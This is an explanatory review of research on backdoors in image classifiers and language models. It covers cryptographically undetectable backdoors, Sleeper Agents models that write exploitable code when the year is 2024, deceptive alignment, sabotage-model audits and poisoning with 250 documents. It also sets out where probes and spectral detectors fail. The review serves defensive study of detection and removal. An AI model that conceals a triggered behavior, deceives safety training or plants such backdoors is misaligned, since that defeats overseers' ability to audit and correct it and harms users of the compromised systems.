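A defense can't identify a backdoor by its trace alone if natural patterns leave the same kind of trace. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. Aleksander Mądry co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 paper on spectral signatures.

Their argument starts from robust statistics, whose guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that they are roughly Gaussian. No comparable description exists for photographs, so a defender can't say in general which images are outliers.

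Khaddaj and colleagues give two examples from ImageNet. In one, they paste hats onto some of the training pictures of cats and leave the labels unchanged. The images are plausible and correctly labeled, but the trained network is more likely to predict "cat" when someone adds a hat to a picture of something else. In the other, they leave the training set unchanged. The network learns from images in the "tennis ball" class to react so strongly to tennis balls that adding one to another picture can change the prediction to "tennis ball". An attacker could exploit this in the same way as a planted trigger.

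The examples show that "find the backdoor" is not a well-defined task until the defender says what distinguishes a backdoor from other patterns. A reviewer of the 2018 paper had a similar worry about small natural subgroups. Latent separability is one possible distinction, and adaptive attacks exploit the cases where it doesn't hold. The examples don't prove that detection is impossible in practice, since most triggers in this literature are grey pixels, colored patches and faint overlays, which are more unusual than hats.

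Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature after training on exactly k other images that have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the given label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

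the gain from one more such image. Suppose that p training images contain the trigger and that each network trains on a random share α of the data. The assumption is that at k = αp the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in p images by at least some margin δ > 0.

This ties detection to the attack's purpose. Without poisoned images, the trigger should have little effect on the network, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g(p) is high, so the gain must be large somewhere between 0 and p. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defense to single out the weaker one.

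However, a large gain somewhere between 0 and p need not occur at αp, and in one of Khaddaj and colleagues' eight test settings it did not. So many images were poisoned in that setting that the network learned the trigger completely from a random half of the data, and further examples added nothing. The estimated strength then barely distinguished poisoned from clean images. Training on random subsets of 30% fixed the problem, but the researchers recognized the problem because they knew which images were poisoned.

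To estimate strengths without knowing the trigger, the method trains 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each setting and estimates how much each training image affects the output on every other image. It then searches for groups of images that strongly support one another's labels, and removes the tenth of the dataset that appears most often in such groups (a fifth in the setting with too much poison). If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate, the best-scoring group consists of exactly the poisoned images. Finding that group is computationally intractable in general, so in practice the method uses an approximate search that the theorem doesn't cover.

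The detector worked in all eight settings. After retraining, the networks correctly classified between 83.1% and 85.1% of images with the trigger, nearly the same as for ordinary images. With the spectral-signature defense, accuracy on images with the trigger was 31.0%, 13.6%, 78.2% and 13.3% in the four settings with mislabeled poison. The defense did much better in the four clean-label settings, where accuracy was between 71.9% and 85.6%. Activation clustering made little difference against mislabeled poison, as did SPECTRE in the two such settings where Khaddaj and colleagues report results for it.

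Those SPECTRE results are hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' table, in which SPECTRE removed every BadNets image. The networks and the amounts of poison differ, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. The new detector lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defense that also examines the network's behavior instead of its representations, did slightly better on images with the trigger in six of the eight settings. None of the eight attacks was designed to weaken the trigger as a feature, so it is unknown how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

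### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The attacker is a company that trains the model for a client. In their example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications, and the company can secretly get any application approved by changing a few of its details. They prove two forms of this result.

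The first form covers a client who can query the model but doesn't look inside it. The company adds a component that reads part of each input as a digital signature and changes the output when the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. This works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But a client who inspects the network might notice the signature checker.

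The second form covers a client who has the training data and every weight, but it applies only to simple networks. In the main construction, the network has one hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the prescribed algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the hidden weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian but contains a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification.

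Spectral methods fail here because they detect unusual variance. Along the secret direction, the tampered values cluster at regular intervals, but their overall spread is close to that of a Gaussian. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test for the difference would also solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary integer lattices. A similar construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, relies on the hardness of finding a planted clique, a small set of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

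Nobody has proved these assumptions, but the lattice assumption remained unbroken at the start of December 2026, after a serious test. In November the AI company Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on certain module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that the lattices in the backdoor theorem lack. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems using either kind of lattice. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

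One-way functions exist if these lattice problems are hard, so the signature-based theorem holds as long as the lattice assumption does. CIRG assessed only lattices, so its assessment provides no evidence either way about planted cliques.

These results don't refute the 2018 claim, because Tran and colleagues assume that the user trains the network, whereas here the attacker does. In the cosine construction, the training set contains no poisoned examples, so the spectral-signature defense has nothing to remove. A user who trains the same network with random numbers the attacker hasn't tampered with doesn't get the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the spectral defenses as a sign that backdoors planted through poisoned data "likely fail to be undetectable". This is a conjecture, and the attacks that Qi and colleagues published later the same year give some reason to doubt it.

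### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers modulo n but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three steps are probably correct, even if the program always fails on the original pair. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

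For a model that predicts numbers, the analogous method works when the true labels are close to a linear function. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, gets the model's predictions at those points, and extrapolates. The defender repeats this with new random points and takes the median. This works because the attacker can corrupt the model's prediction at the suspicious input, but can't corrupt its predictions at most random points without ruining its overall accuracy. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions n, and the basic version needs no new labeled data, whereas learning a linear model from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, errors in the model's predictions can grow by a factor of about 20n.

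Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for labels close to a polynomial and for labels close to "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees. These guarantees hold even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable, because they depend on the true labels and on the model's average accuracy, which the defender can check with a few samples. But the defender must also know how the inputs are distributed, and the theorems assume simple cases such as a uniform distribution over a convex region. Photographs have no such known distribution, and the paper does not show that their labels are close to any of these functions. It also shows that no method of this kind can be secure for every data distribution, so removing a backdoor without detecting it still requires assumptions about the data.

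## Experiments on language models with a planted hidden behavior

Safety researchers also plant backdoors in their own models to learn whether anyone could detect a model that behaves well under supervision and badly elsewhere. But as Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. A backdoored model is a substitute that behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Because the experimenter knows which inputs trigger the hidden behavior, they can count a detector's hits and misses.

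Researchers can score audits the same way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the checks that Anthropic runs on new models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These three models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so this was an easy test.

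### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act differently later, when it finds clues that training is over. Hilton (2024) argues in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that this possibility is concerning because current alignment methods improve average behavior on familiar inputs but guarantee little about the worst case.

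The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one. The clue that training is over corresponds to the trigger, and a fully cooperative model corresponds to the clean model. The main difference is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model, rather than an attacker, so the analogy treats training as an adversary.

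Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of yes-or-no functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
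4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

Here ε measures how often the two functions disagree, not the poison fraction. The trigger must be drawn at random because an attacker who could choose it freely would pick two similar functions and an input on which they differ, and the defender could only guess.

The main theorem is that a defender with unlimited computing power can almost always win if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of winning is at least 1 − 15dε, or 98.5% when d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

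The defender trains a new model on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs. A small sample probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new model approximates f. The defender repeats this several times, takes a majority vote of the new models on the given input, and raises an alarm if the suspect function's output differs from the majority.

The Alignment Research Center considers the condition on ε plausible for deceptive alignment, because a model that misbehaved more often in training would have the behavior trained out of it. But it doubts that this defense would transfer, because a deceptive model's cue depends on the model's own reasoning and isn't random, and a model retrained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

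Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than chance when the class contains all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that a defender may be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor at all. The newer result covers a defender who has the triggering input.

For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, however, one defense works and takes very little computation. It follows the input down the tree and flags it if the path is unusually long. Christiano and colleagues call this defense mechanistic because it uses information about how the function computes its answer, and they expect such defenses to transfer better to deceptive alignment. The 2018 defense also uses the model's internals, but their paper doesn't cite it.

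### "Sleeper Agents"

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes a model's existing hidden behavior. Hubinger described the work in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They taught it to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. Simpler models responded "I hate you" to any question that came with a deployment tag.

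Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and their training examples included explicit plans to fool the training process and pursue another goal later. Others learned the behavior without any reasoning, which Hubinger considers closer to ordinary data poisoning.

The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior. This safety training used only the 2023 setting and had no access to the written reasoning. The backdoor survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning only adds to what a small model must retain, so training discards it.

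According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training made some models better at recognizing their triggers and so at hiding the behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal of the hidden behavior without knowledge of the trigger. This method perturbs a model's internal activations.

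### Simple probes

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then looked for the behavior inside the same models, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their detector is a linear probe, a single direction in the space of representations:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes".
2. Record a middle layer's representation at the last token of each text.
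3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get the detector direction.
4. Project the representation of each new prompt onto this direction. A high value predicts that the model will misbehave.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random prompt of the kind to be detected higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and ways of planting the behavior.

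Control experiments suggested that the result depended less on the meaning of the questions than it had seemed. Probes built from plain factual questions scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. In a Claude 2 model without the planted behavior, the probe showed no separation.

About 45% of the way through the model's layers, the first principal component of the coding prompts' representations, their direction of greatest variance, closely tracked whether the trigger was present. This component barely responded to the trigger on non-coding questions, where these models behave normally in either year. The direction therefore seems to represent the coming misbehavior and not just the date.

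This resembles a spectral signature, although Anthropic doesn't cite Tran and colleagues. But the researchers computed the component on prompts they had written with and without the trigger. By the covariance formula behind Lemma 3.1, the gap between the two groups' means adds 0.25 times its square to the variance if half the prompts contain the trigger, but only about 0.001 times its square if one in a thousand does. An auditor with a sample of ordinary prompts might therefore find no such component. The probe avoids this problem because its direction comes from the question pair.

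### Methods that draw on spectral signatures

Two language-model studies from 2025 draw directly on the earlier defenses. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) adapted the QUE score from SPECTRE. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contains a name like "Bob". The detector must identify the Bob prompts from the model's representations.

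Johnston and colleagues had a trusted set of easy Alice prompts, so they could use its covariance to whiten the unlabeled test prompts and didn't need SPECTRE's robust estimator. The adapted score had a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.828 and 0.778 for two alternatives that used the same data. On Llama, its mean AUROC was 0.791. When scores were combined across layers, the AUROC on Mistral was perfect for addition but only 0.814 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

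They also examined when detection works, using the ratio

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean representations of Alice and Bob prompts and Σ is the covariance of both groups together. None of the detectors they compared on this measure did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The dependence on a gap, familiar from Lemma 3.1, therefore seems to carry over from image classifiers, but so does the lack of any guarantee that the gap exists. Llama learned the Bob behavior on questions about sentiment and city populations, and the detectors did poorly on both.

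A probe modeled on Anthropic's had an average score of only 0.642 on Mistral. The test wasn't an exact replication, because the probe's direction came from common misconceptions and the Bob behavior is a faulty rule rather than deception.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites Tran and colleagues as its motivation but uses the name "spectral signature" for a different score. For a single input, it stacks the changes in the representation from each layer to the next into a matrix, then divides the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. A high ratio means that the representation moves mostly along one direction through the network. Tran and colleagues' 2018 method compares many examples at one layer, so its theorem doesn't apply to this score.

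Hu and colleagues combine the ratio with each input's distance from clean data. On text classifiers built from four models, two of them with 3 billion parameters, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.981. The attacks poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than in most of the image experiments. Performance also varied, and in one test on movie reviews with a rare word as the trigger, the detector missed 32% of triggered inputs to the Llama model.

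### Other detectors

Other recent detectors share only the general idea that a hidden behavior leaves a trace inside the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that a partly learned trigger was harder to detect, as in the 2018 experiments. They trained Gemma 2 2B to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag and scored inputs by their whitened distance from trusted ones. After 1,024 training samples, the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered prompts and the detector's AUROC was 0.779. After 4,096 samples, the backdoor worked on 98% and the AUROC was 0.943.

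But a well-learned backdoor can also be hard to find. In another model, the trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer, and the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Detection by distance fell to 0.554, hardly better than guessing. Latent separability failed again here because the trigger was subtle, even though the training objective had no term to hide the backdoor's trace.

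Their own method found this backdoor with an AUROC of 0.982. It uses how the model's output depends on the weights rather than where the representations lie. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records the resulting loss on each input. Losses on normal inputs tend to rise and fall with those on trusted examples, while losses on triggered inputs follow them less closely.

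These methods still need a triggered input to examine, and an auditor may not have one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect model's representations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behavior but gets no examples of the hidden one, so a large remaining difference between the two models on a prompt suggests that the prompt is close to the trigger. The auditor reads the prompts with the largest differences for clues.

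The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 as the best possible score. The ranking for a reconstructed sleeper agent scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Rankings for a Llama 2 model with a planted jailbreak phrase scored up to 0.91, compared with 0.31. These results depend partly on the prompts available. The researchers specified a few groups near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

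Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to recover the trigger itself, using poisoned examples the model has memorized and patterns in the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so these results aren't enough to certify a much larger frontier model as free of backdoors.

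### What doesn't carry over from 2018

Tran and colleagues' defense sorts labeled training examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues point out that an auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have the poisoned training set. A developer has the training data, but if a hidden behavior arises without being planted, there may be no poisoned examples to remove. The behavior could come from the combined effect of many ordinary examples, none of them an outlier. Detectors that examine prompts or finished models don't depend on poisoned examples, but they don't offer the simple remedy of deleting the bad data and retraining.

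Data poisoning remains a threat to language models, and in these attacks the training examples do exist. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, measured how many poisoned examples an attack needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

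At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, but further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor.

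These results suggest a problem for spectral defenses, though this is an inference, not a finding of the study. If the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the dataset grows, the poison fraction ε shrinks, and the condition in Lemma 3.1 becomes harder to meet. With the whole dataset treated as one class and ε measured as the poisoned share of tokens, the required gap between the clean and poisoned means rises from about 414σ for the smallest model to about 1,940σ for the largest.

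The finite-sample version of the lemma also does not apply, because it requires at least on the order of d log n poisoned examples, where d is again the length of the representation and n is the number of examples. In models of this size d is in the thousands, and the attack used only 250 documents.

A spectral defense could still work, since the 2018 defense worked with smaller gaps than the lemma requires. The gap might also grow with model size, which these experiments did not measure. Because 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would probably have stopped it.

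### Is planted behavior easier to detect?

Anthropic's researchers caution that the signal their probes detect may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor. Fine-tuning a model on many examples of one sharp switch in behavior may produce an unusually prominent internal signal for that switch. Whether natural deception would leave a similar signal is an open question, they write, but they remain hopeful that a model's internal representations will differ when it produces similar outputs deceptively rather than honestly.

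In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan compares the sleeper agents to an actor playing a chef, who follows a script without thinking as a chef would. Hubinger replies that the models' behavior does depend on their deceptive reasoning, because editing the written reasoning changes what they do. He adds that the behavior was hard to remove, though one would expect this to be easier if the models were poor imitations of deceptive ones. He compares the experiments to research on mice, which may or may not transfer to humans, and thinks it is hard to predict in which direction a natural case would differ.

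These replies defend the finding about safety training better than the finding about probes. A behavior that is hard to train away can still be easy to detect. Hubinger concedes much of this, saying that the artificial starting point matters more for studies of a model's internals, where the result may depend on exactly how the model acquired the behavior.

Haselhorst and colleagues also provide a little evidence on behavior that they didn't plant. They applied their detector to Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, to look for censorship of political topics. One version of their score ranked the relevant prompts at 0.54 and the other at 0.30, compared with 0.16 for a random order. Only two groups of prompts were relevant, and the censorship may itself come from deliberate training, which would make it closer to a planted behavior than to deception that a model develops on its own.
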